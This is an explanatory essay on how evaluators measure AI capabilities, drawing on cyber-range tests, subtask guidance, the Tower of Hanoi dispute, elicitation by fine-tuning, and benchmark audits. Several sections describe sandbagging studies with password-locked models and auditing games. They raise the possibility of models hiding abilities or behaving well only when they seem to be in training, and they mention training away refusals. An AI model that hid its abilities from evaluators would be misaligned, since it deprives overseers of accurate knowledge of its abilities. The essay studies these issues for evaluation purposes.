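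AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the task. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16 steps over ten attempts without finishing any of them. Opus 4.6 looks somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview when measured by average steps, but it looks unable to take over the network when only completions are counted.

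Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three attempts it finished. The seven unfinished attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's usual total, so most of Mythos Preview's lead came from the three it finished.

Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten attempts. There may have been a particular obstacle that it couldn't pass, or it may have failed every time just by chance. If every step were equally reliable and the first failure ended the run, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22 per cent of the time, and would fail all ten attempts in about one of every twelve sets of ten.

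For a network's owner, the number of completions is the more obvious measure of danger, though an intruder who gets halfway can already do damage. The average number of steps completed was the better guide to how the next model would perform. Opus 4.6 never finished the task, but its average of 16 steps suggested that a model soon would. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview is better. Laboratory trials with people show the same gap between completing steps and completing the whole task.

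The average also depends on what evaluators count as a step. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses results from the same network but groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores each run by the milestones it reached. A model that completes many small steps near the start and then gets stuck will look better when scored by steps than by milestones. Whether a run completes the whole task doesn't depend on how the task is divided.

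A failure early in a chain of steps can hide how a model would have done on the later ones. AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", is meant to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and AISI points out that this doesn't necessarily mean it is bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators could have tested this by starting the model beyond the office network. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts in May.

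Both networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty. On a defended network, some mistakes that are harmless here would end the attack, so retrying would help the model much less.

### Giving a model the steps

In AISI's tests the model has to find the steps itself, whereas subtask guidance supplies them. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which is among the best-known experiments with subtask guidance, uses 40 tasks from professional capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Each task has a series of questions that lead up to the flag. The first might ask which file contains the account details, and the next which file contains the flaw. The last always asks for the flag, so the success rate on that question can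 be compared with the success rate of an agent that received only the goal.

The guidance helped less than one might expect. This table shows the results for single attempts.

| Model | Found the flag unguided | Found the flag with guidance | Share of all questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
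| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 70b Chat | 5.0% | 7.5% | 8.2% |

Four models did better with guidance, three did worse and one did the same. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the largest change, for Llama 3.1 405B, is three tasks, and most of the other changes could easily be due to chance. The models rank differently again in the last column. OpenAI's o1-preview answered the most questions but found only four flags with guidance, while GPT-4o found seven despite answering far fewer questions.

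Guidance helped most clearly when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a fuller terminal and counted the best of three attempts. The model's success rate rose from 20 per cent without guidance to 27.5 per cent with it. With guidance, it solved a task that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours, whereas the hardest task it solved without guidance had taken the fastest team 11 minutes. Guidance did not help with the hardest task in the set, which took the fastest team nearly 25 hours. The questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could apply it.

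The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of dividing the task into steps. An unguided agent had 15 turns for the whole task, while a guided one had five turns for each question, so a task with five questions allowed up to 25. The questions also gave away information. For example, an agent asked which file contains the flaw in the login check learns that the login check has a flaw.

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) tested two GPT-4o agents on 33 purpose-built vulnerable systems, 22 of them simple exercises and 11 based on publicly known flaws in real software. One agent worked alone. For the other, a person divided the task into subtasks, assigned them one at a time and could change the plan along the way. The agent reported on each subtask before receiving the next. The agent working alone succeeded on 7 of the 33 systems (21 per cent) and the assisted agent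 on 21 (64 per cent). On the 11 systems based on real flaws, the agent working alone succeeded on one and the assisted agent on eight.

GPT-4o thus gained 43 percentage points with a person's help in one experiment and five with a fixed list of questions in the other. The tasks were different, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of help, but a person can respond to the agent's mistakes in a way that a fixed list can't. One of the example instructions that Gioacchini and colleagues print tells the agent that its last step failed and that it should correct the mistake. In effect, the person was doing the error recovery that an agent needs to complete a long chain of steps. The software also cleared the agent's working memory after each subtask, which, according to Gioacchini and colleagues, helped the agent concentrate. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the plan, the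 corrections and the shorter memory.

On the systems it failed to break into, the agent working alone still completed 39 per cent of the intermediate steps on average. With the real flaws, it always found the target machine but identified the vulnerable application only about half the time. The assisted agent got through the early stages on all 11 systems. Here guidance mostly helped GPT-4o past an obstacle near the start, after which it could often complete the remaining steps.

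Today's models have less need of having a task divided into steps, but doing so still changes their scores. In the repair experiments by Shi and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.4 did better when it didn't have to find the flaw first.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In 2025 a disagreement about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle, raised the same questions more sharply. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Every move follows a simple rule, so researchers can make the task longer without making any step harder.

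*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, on this puzzle and three others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but the models began to fail at around eight, and with more disks their success rate fell to zero. Near that point their trains of thought also became shorter, although they were still well within the length limit. The paper concluded that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

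The most surprising result in "The Illusion of Thinking" is that models failed the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at about the same number of disks even when the prompt gave them the solution method and they only had to carry it out. This suggests that their failures were not caused by the lack of a plan.

A constant error rate at each move doesn't fully explain the results. If a model were equally likely to make a mistake at every move, its first mistake would come after about the same number of moves regardless of the number of disks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves without a mistake with ten disks, and made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve.

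Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiment was at fault. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main criticisms, some stronger than others.

The best objection concerns River Crossing, another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and scored every answer as a failure, so those scores don't measure the models' ability. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in 11 moves.

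Lawsen also argues that the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a full list for twelve disks takes some 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000, but a list for thirteen takes 82,000 and doesn't. The limit can't explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing a replication in which a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some of the failures, but Shojaee and colleagues also recorded where the first error came, and a decision to save space wouldn't explain a wrong move at step 50.

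Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits that the trials were too few to be conclusive. This changes the success condition, because a model that knows the method, which is in many textbooks, can write the program even if it can't carry out 32,767 moves without a mistake. A user who only wanted the list of moves could run the program and get it in a second. An evaluator who concluded from the first experiment that the models couldn't give such a user a solution for 15 disks would therefore have been wrong.

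### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, kept the original success condition but changed how the work was divided. They used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the current position and returned one move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the same one-step division as a baseline on this puzzle and another, explains that discarding the history prevents earlier errors in the text from causing new ones.

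This alone would not have been enough. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time at each move would almost certainly go wrong within the first thousand. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move repeatedly, until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins the vote with probability

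*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and a required lead of three votes, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, which gives a 34 per cent chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Requiring a lead of four votes divides the error rate per move by 99 and raises that chance to 99 per cent.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gave the right move in 40 per cent of tries and the same wrong move in the other 60, requiring a lead of four votes would cut its chance of success from 40 to about 16 per cent. For the same reason, the method is vulnerable to samples that share a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by discarding badly formed answers, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong has probably made other mistakes too.

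The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and relatively small models without special training in reasoning were enough. So a model's failure to complete a long task in one response is poor evidence that nobody can complete it with that model. Harding and Sharadin might count such an elaborate scaffold as a new model, but the person using it still gets the task done.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues asked what a model can do by itself in a single long answer, and their finding about that still holds after this experiment, except on the impossible puzzles. Meyerson and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined the steps, and they call the automatic discovery of good divisions an open question. The Tower of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide, because the steps are all alike and the whole position fits in a few lines. Breaking into a company's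 network is harder to divide, because an attacker doesn't know the state of the network or which actions are possible.

### Who supplies the missing ability

All of these experiments invite the objection that whoever divides the task supplies the ability that the model lacks. If an expert breaks a job into pieces so small that anyone could do them, the result is evidence of the expert's ability rather than the model's. The thief who reads out ten digits to Maisy has divided "open the safe" into ten steps, so her opening it this way doesn't show that she can crack a safe.

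*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, October 2026) illustrates the objection with measurements from a harmless task, editing a three-dimensional scene in response to typed requests. The model has to work out which object the user means, which operation to perform and what values to use. Gowda tested nine models on the whole task, then let ordinary software find the objects and choose the operation wherever the request was clear. The table compares the smallest model, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, with Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models available.

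| Part of the task | Smallest model, before | Smallest model, after | Fable 5.1, before | Fable 5.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the object | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Naming an unlabelled part | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The software now does most of the task for both models, so the smallest model nearly matches Fable 5.1's results, although it has learned nothing. Even with the software, it chooses the operation less well than Fable 5.1 did without it.

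The models still had to name an unlabelled part of an object from its description, because this has no fixed procedure that software could follow, and the stronger models still tended to do it better. The software also cannot find anything until somebody has written such labels, so Gowda describes the effort as shifted, not eliminated. The study covers only one kind of task and has nine labelling questions, so the gap between 67 and 100 per cent amounts to three answers.

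Evaluators could use this comparison as a check by giving the same divided task to a strong model and a very weak one. If both do equally well, dividing the task has probably removed most of its difficulty, and evaluators can learn little about either model from the score. If the strong model still does much better, it is contributing something that the plan doesn't contain. A plan can also leave the real difficulty in place. *Cybench*'s hardest task is an extreme case, since no model could finish it even with guidance.

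The objection therefore applies well to Gowda's software, but not to the Tower of Hanoi result, where giving models the solution method didn't help. Those models had the plan but couldn't follow it reliably. Meyerson and colleagues made them reliable through repetition and voting, which cost money but require no insight into the particular move.

Even where the objection is right, it matters how hard the missing part is to get. Phuong and colleagues also measured how much expert help their agents needed at each milestone. A natural unit for such help is the bit. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. An expert who picks the best of four plans proposed by the model supplies at most two bits, whereas Maisy needs about 33 because there are ten billion possible combinations.

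Counting the bits a model lacks shows when trial and error could replace an expert. If it lacks five bits, there are only 32 possibilities, and a user who can easily check each result can try them all. But the count does not measure how rare the knowledge is. Choosing the right one of four plans may take years of training, while instructions containing thousands of bits may be available in a public manual.

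People who misuse models can also divide tasks into steps, so evaluators who want to support a claim that a model can't do a task should test it with the kind of plan that the people in their threat model could get. For a novice, that might be a general outline from a textbook or a plan written by the model itself. For an expert, it might be a detailed plan with corrections along the way. If the model succeeds with its own plan, its success can't be attributed to a plan that someone else supplied.

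## Experiments on training, tools and computing budget

A model that fails with every prompt and plan evaluators give it may still succeed after further training, with better tools or with a larger computing budget. Evaluators can't directly observe the model's best performance, but they can estimate how far its score falls short of that by fixing the problems that seem fixable and rerunning the test.

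AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. How much an attacker can improve a model's performance through elicitation depends on their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so AISI also uses elicitation experiments to judge what different kinds of attacker could get a model to do.

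### Which failures evaluators should fix

A procedure from 2024, written mainly for tests of autonomous agents, begins with basic elicitation. Evaluators train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures:

- *Spurious* failures have little to do with the model's ability, and a fix for one works on nearly every task. Examples are refusals and software bugs that cut off the instructions.
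- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on one task but may do harm on another. An agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step could check less, but would then miss more mistakes elsewhere.

Suppose an agent translating the library program into Go stops after the first function to ask whether it should continue. Nobody answers, and the run ends, as happened to o4-mini in the CyberGym experiments. The evaluators treat this mistake as spurious because an attentive person who knew no programming could spot it, the agent makes it repeatedly, and a general instruction would prevent it on other tasks too. They tell the agent that nobody will reply and run the task again.

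This time the agent finishes, but its program charges $3 for the book that is ten days late, while the Python program charged $2. The agent lacked a fact about rounding that matters to this task and few others, so no general instruction would have supplied it. The evaluators classify the failure as real. They can try to fix such mistakes on a separate set of practice tasks, with more training or better tools, but they don't correct any that remain in the final test, because that would give the model the answers.

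Users may still be able to fix a failure that evaluators class as real. A librarian who noticed the wrong fine, for example, could correct it with one sentence. Evaluators who follow the procedure therefore add a safety margin for improvements that other people may find later. They also state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Another team can check this claim by trying to beat their score.

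The procedure's developers described it as informed guesswork. They had not yet used it for a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that failures fall into these groups. They suggested checking an evaluation by running it on a model whose hidden ability is known in advance.

### Models with a known hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and badly otherwise. They then tried different methods of restoring the good performance without the password. Because they could measure the full ability by using the password, they knew how much of it each method had recovered.

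The most effective method was fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematical problem, a single correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information.

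When Greenblatt and colleagues used a weaker model's answers as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below their own best, however many demonstrations they received. This is a problem for evaluators who can't do the task well enough to provide good demonstrations themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude before testing it for dangerous capabilities, and argue that this weakens the conclusions of those tests.

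They also tried reinforcement learning, which requires a way to tell good answers from bad but no demonstrations. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, a program picked the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. After 50 rounds, the model recovered most of its hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. The method did worse in mathematics, where the locked model initially gave too few right answers to learn from.

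These models were small by today's standards, and Greenblatt and colleagues had added the lock at the end of training, which might have made it easy to undo. In a toy experiment, they instead locked a model from the start of training. Recovering the ability then took two to four times as many examples, which was still not many.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem harder by not telling evaluators which models were hiding an ability. (Sandbagging means concealing an ability, usually by underperforming on a test.) One team prepared five models. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking exercises. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them had distracting habits. A second team examined the models for 160 person-hours without training them. It classified one of the five correctly and confidently declared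 Cedar the only model fit for release. After 80 more hours in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

The table includes experiments that Taylor and colleagues ran after the game.

| Method | Effect on Cedar and Oak | Effect on honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Unreliable, with little gain for Cedar | Some gained more than Cedar |
| Training on one correct example of the same task | Recovered all the hidden ability | Gains of about 10 points on some tests, and far more at noughts and crosses |
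| Training on an example of a different task | Recovered much of Cedar's ability but almost none of Oak's | A gain of 10 points for one model on one test |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gain, and often a loss | No gain, and often a loss |

Training on one example recovered the hidden ability but didn't reliably show which models had been hiding it, because honest models sometimes improved too. This matters little for a claim that a model can't do something, since evaluators need to see its best performance whether or not it had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest focusing on elicitation instead of detection.

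Oak's result is more troublesome for evaluators of dangerous capabilities, because training it on one task revealed almost none of its hidden ability on another. Evaluators may need a correct example of the dangerous task to be sure of bringing out such an ability, and writing one could be hazardous or beyond their skill.

Training against refusals had worked in earlier studies of locked models, including *The Elicitation Game* by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025). Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers often used training examples much more similar to the tests, which may explain the difference. They also warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from a model that underperforms for reasons of its own, which might adapt to the evaluators' efforts.

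### Tasks that people can check but not do

One optimistic hypothesis is that if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can tell whether it has done it, then with rare exceptions they can get it to do the task using existing training methods. For example, suppose a blue banana will appear on a computer's screen only if somebody has broken into the computer. The owner doesn't know how to break in, but will know at once if a model has.

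The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the necessary knowledge, so training only has to bring it out. Training directly strengthens whatever in the model produced a better result, which may be hard to resist even for a model that fails deliberately. If the hypothesis is true, failure that persists through good training is strong evidence of inability, even if the model is disposed to deceive its evaluators.

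A weaker and safer version applies to tasks that people can already do, because they can write demonstrations, and training on good demonstrations worked best for Greenblatt and colleagues. For the blue banana, the owner has no demonstration and can only reward success, so the model has to succeed at least occasionally before there is anything to reward. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, a round of 640 attempts has a 53 per cent chance of containing no success. If it succeeds once in a million, 50 such rounds have a 97 per cent chance of containing none. A model that deliberately underperforms might never succeed.

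Whether the hypothesis is true also depends on what "capable" means. If a model is capable of a task only when it can be trained to do it, the hypothesis is true by definition and evaluators learn nothing from it. One proposed fix is to call a model capable if it *would* do the task after training on, say, a thousand examples written by people who knew how, even if no such people exist. The hypothesis could then be false, because evaluators might have no way to get those examples.

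Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't cover tasks whose results nobody can check, such as proposing research ideas that will prove useful in ten years. It also doesn't cover what a model could do with a better scaffold or new tools. Unless evaluators can recognise the rare exceptions in advance, any particular failure might be one of them. Taylor and colleagues add that a model might perform well whenever it seems to be in training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

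### Teaching a skill instead of revealing it

One objection is that a model that succeeds after enough training may have learned the skill from the evaluators. In that case, the result shows only that someone could train an incapable model to become capable.

Taylor and colleagues found that one example of a won game of noughts and crosses raised most models' scores to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Oak's results on hacking exercises are harder to explain. Training on one example raised its score by about 35 percentage points, but the password raised it by only 13, so restoring the hidden ability can't account for the whole gain. Part of the excess may be an artefact of training for many rounds and keeping the version that scored best on the test.

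The objection applies less to the programming results of Greenblatt and colleagues, because one solved exercise can't teach a model to program. A model that goes on to solve many other exercises must have had most of the skill already. The objection is weakest when the training set is small and the test problems differ from it, and strongest when evaluators train the model on thousands of expert solutions to similar problems.

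The training method doesn't determine whether training creates a capability or elicits an existing one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common. A rising score isn't enough to tell the two apart, since scores can rise with more data in either case. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure from information theory, based on how many bits it takes to encode the training examples while the model learns from them.

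A simpler check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

Whether this matters depends on who could do the training. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not include a French–English dictionary. They note that this definition suits models available only through a company's service. If attackers have the weights, they can train the model too, and the harm to their victims is the same whether the training taught the skill or revealed it. In that case, evaluators need to know how much the training would cost and who could do it.

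### OpenAI's worst-case training of an open-weight model

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complained that most companies never test versions trained for a particular dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited public evidence that it had followed through.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, OpenAI, August 2025) reports a test of this kind. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

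They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without much effect on its general ability. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and improved its use of a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises.

On one test of written answers about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model did better than human experts. The retrained model remained well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had trained it specifically for that. Extra computation didn't always help. They had several copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer. This kind of voting had worked for the Tower of Hanoi, but it didn't improve results on the two biology tests where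 they tried it.

Overall, the retrained model was weaker than o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

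This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, but it relies partly on OpenAI's assessment of o3. If o3 was more dangerous than OpenAI thought, the retrained model might have been too. The claim that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already get is better supported. Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained model with rival open-weight models that they had not retrained, so they probably underestimated what the rivals could do.

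The result also applies only to the training methods and scaffolds available at the time of testing. OpenAI can't recall the weights, and people can keep combining them with newer methods and better scaffolds. The safety margin for later improvements therefore has to be larger for an open-weight model than for one that its developer can withdraw.

### Success as a function of budget

Changing the budget is simpler than retraining a model and can affect results as much. In an experiment reported in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual for hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used software that summarised earlier work so that the agent could continue after filling its context window. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million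 let the models solve roughly another 8 per cent of the tasks.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion.

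At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. This is cheap for an attacker with one target, but evaluators need to run several attempts at each of many tasks. To help choose a limit, Irregular proposed calculating the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, using invented numbers, if attempts cost $2 each and one in a hundred succeeds, a success costs $200. If they cost $10 and one in five succeeds, it costs $50. If they cost $40 and one in four succeeds, it costs $160, because much of the extra money is spent on attempts that would fail anyway.

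Stopping at the cheapest point is sensible when testing whether an attack would be profitable. That point is too low to support a claim that a state couldn't carry out the attack, since a state may be willing to spend $160 instead of $50.

A fixed limit also distorts comparisons between tasks and between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a limit of 10 million would have made all of them look incapable of it.

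AISI also estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time a human would need, that the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time. These were about 2 hours long with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since AISI gave the longest task in the set as 12 hours. Newer models tend to gain more from a larger budget, so the token limit also affects estimates of progress. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

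More tokens don't improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying out an attack. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that performance eventually levels off for models from every period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much computation when it runs to match the original.

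Results also depend on how an agent may use its budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes an experiment with six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark, but the feedback mattered most on difficult academic questions and on repairs to real software. Such feedback is fair in a hacking test, because an attacker can see whether an attack has worked, but it would overstate how useful a model is to people who could not recognise a right answer. Splitting the tokens among separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions, and least with tasks where the agent works in a computer environment that keeps the results of its earlier actions.

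Evaluators can therefore report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. The low end shows what someone with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound. For example, AISI found in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview's performance on simulated networks was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A curve that has levelled off is better evidence of what the model can't do, unless a time limit or a cap on turns flattened it.

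## Audits of task defects and scoring rules

Some tests mark correct work as wrong, which a model can't overcome with more training or a larger budget. Others pass a model that hasn't done the task. To find these faults, researchers audit the test. They read its instructions, its scoring rules and the models' attempts, and decide whether each attempt was scored correctly.

Vague instructions and overly strict tests make capable models fail. Suppose evaluators score the library program with a test that calls a Go function named OverdueFine, but never tell the model to use that name. A model that names its function LateFee fails even if it calculates every fine correctly. Leaked answers and loopholes also let incapable models pass. If the model can find the finished Go program online or edit the file of expected results, a pass is no evidence that it can translate code.

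A test can have both faults at once, and they may cancel out. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, α the share of correct solutions that the test rejects, and β the share of failed attempts that it accepts. The model's score is then

*c*(1 − α) + (1 − *c*)β.

If the error rates α and β are both 20 per cent, a model that solves half the tasks scores 50 per cent. But a model that solves 90 per cent scores 74 per cent, and one that solves 10 per cent scores 26 per cent, so the errors lower a strong model's score and raise a weak one's. Evaluators can't correct the scores without knowing both error rates, which may differ between models.

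### The 2024 review of SWE-bench

The most thoroughly audited evaluations are a family of programming benchmarks that began with SWE-bench in 2023. SWE-bench takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a user's bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. The scoring program then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the edited code has to pass all of them. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and the others check that nothing else has broken.

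OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. If the scores were too low, OpenAI would underestimate a risk. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a problem based on a user's report that a library ignored one of its options. The problem was nearly impossible because the hidden test required the repaired code to issue a warning in an exact wording, which the project's developers had settled on in a discussion that the agent never saw.

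OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems drawn at random from SWE-bench. Each problem received separate ratings from three developers, and OpenAI kept the most severe. By this rule, 38.3 per cent of the problems had unclear descriptions and 61.1 per cent had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the problems for these or other reasons.

Because the sample was random, these shares apply to SWE-bench as a whole, but keeping the worst rating for each problem inflates them. If three reviewers each independently objected to one sound problem in five, about 49 per cent of sound problems would get at least one objection (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). OpenAI knowingly discarded some good problems to be more confident in the rest.

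OpenAI chose 500 of the problems that remained after its review for a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score rose from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on the new one. Part of the rise may have come from a larger share of easy problems, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones. This would be expected if the review had removed impossible problems rather than hard ones.

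The discarded problems can't all have been impossible, however. If SWE-bench Verified is typical of the 31.7 per cent of problems that survived the review, GPT-4o's successes on those problems account for about 10.5 of its original 16 points (0.317 × 33.2). The other 5.5 points would have come from the discarded problems, so it would have solved about 8 per cent of them.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

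The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark. It reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every problem that an engineer had flagged.

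They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the description left open. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the description didn't mention, so many valid repairs failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three. Models often fixed the reported fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven problems had miscellaneous defects.

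OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found 82 of them, or 59.4 per cent, to be flawed. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they are overrepresented among such problems. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests must accept at least some solutions, but they might reject other valid ones or accept bad ones.

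If all 82 flawed problems, 16.4 per cent of the total, were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best model had already scored 80.9 per cent, so it would have had only 2.7 percentage points left to gain instead of 19.1.

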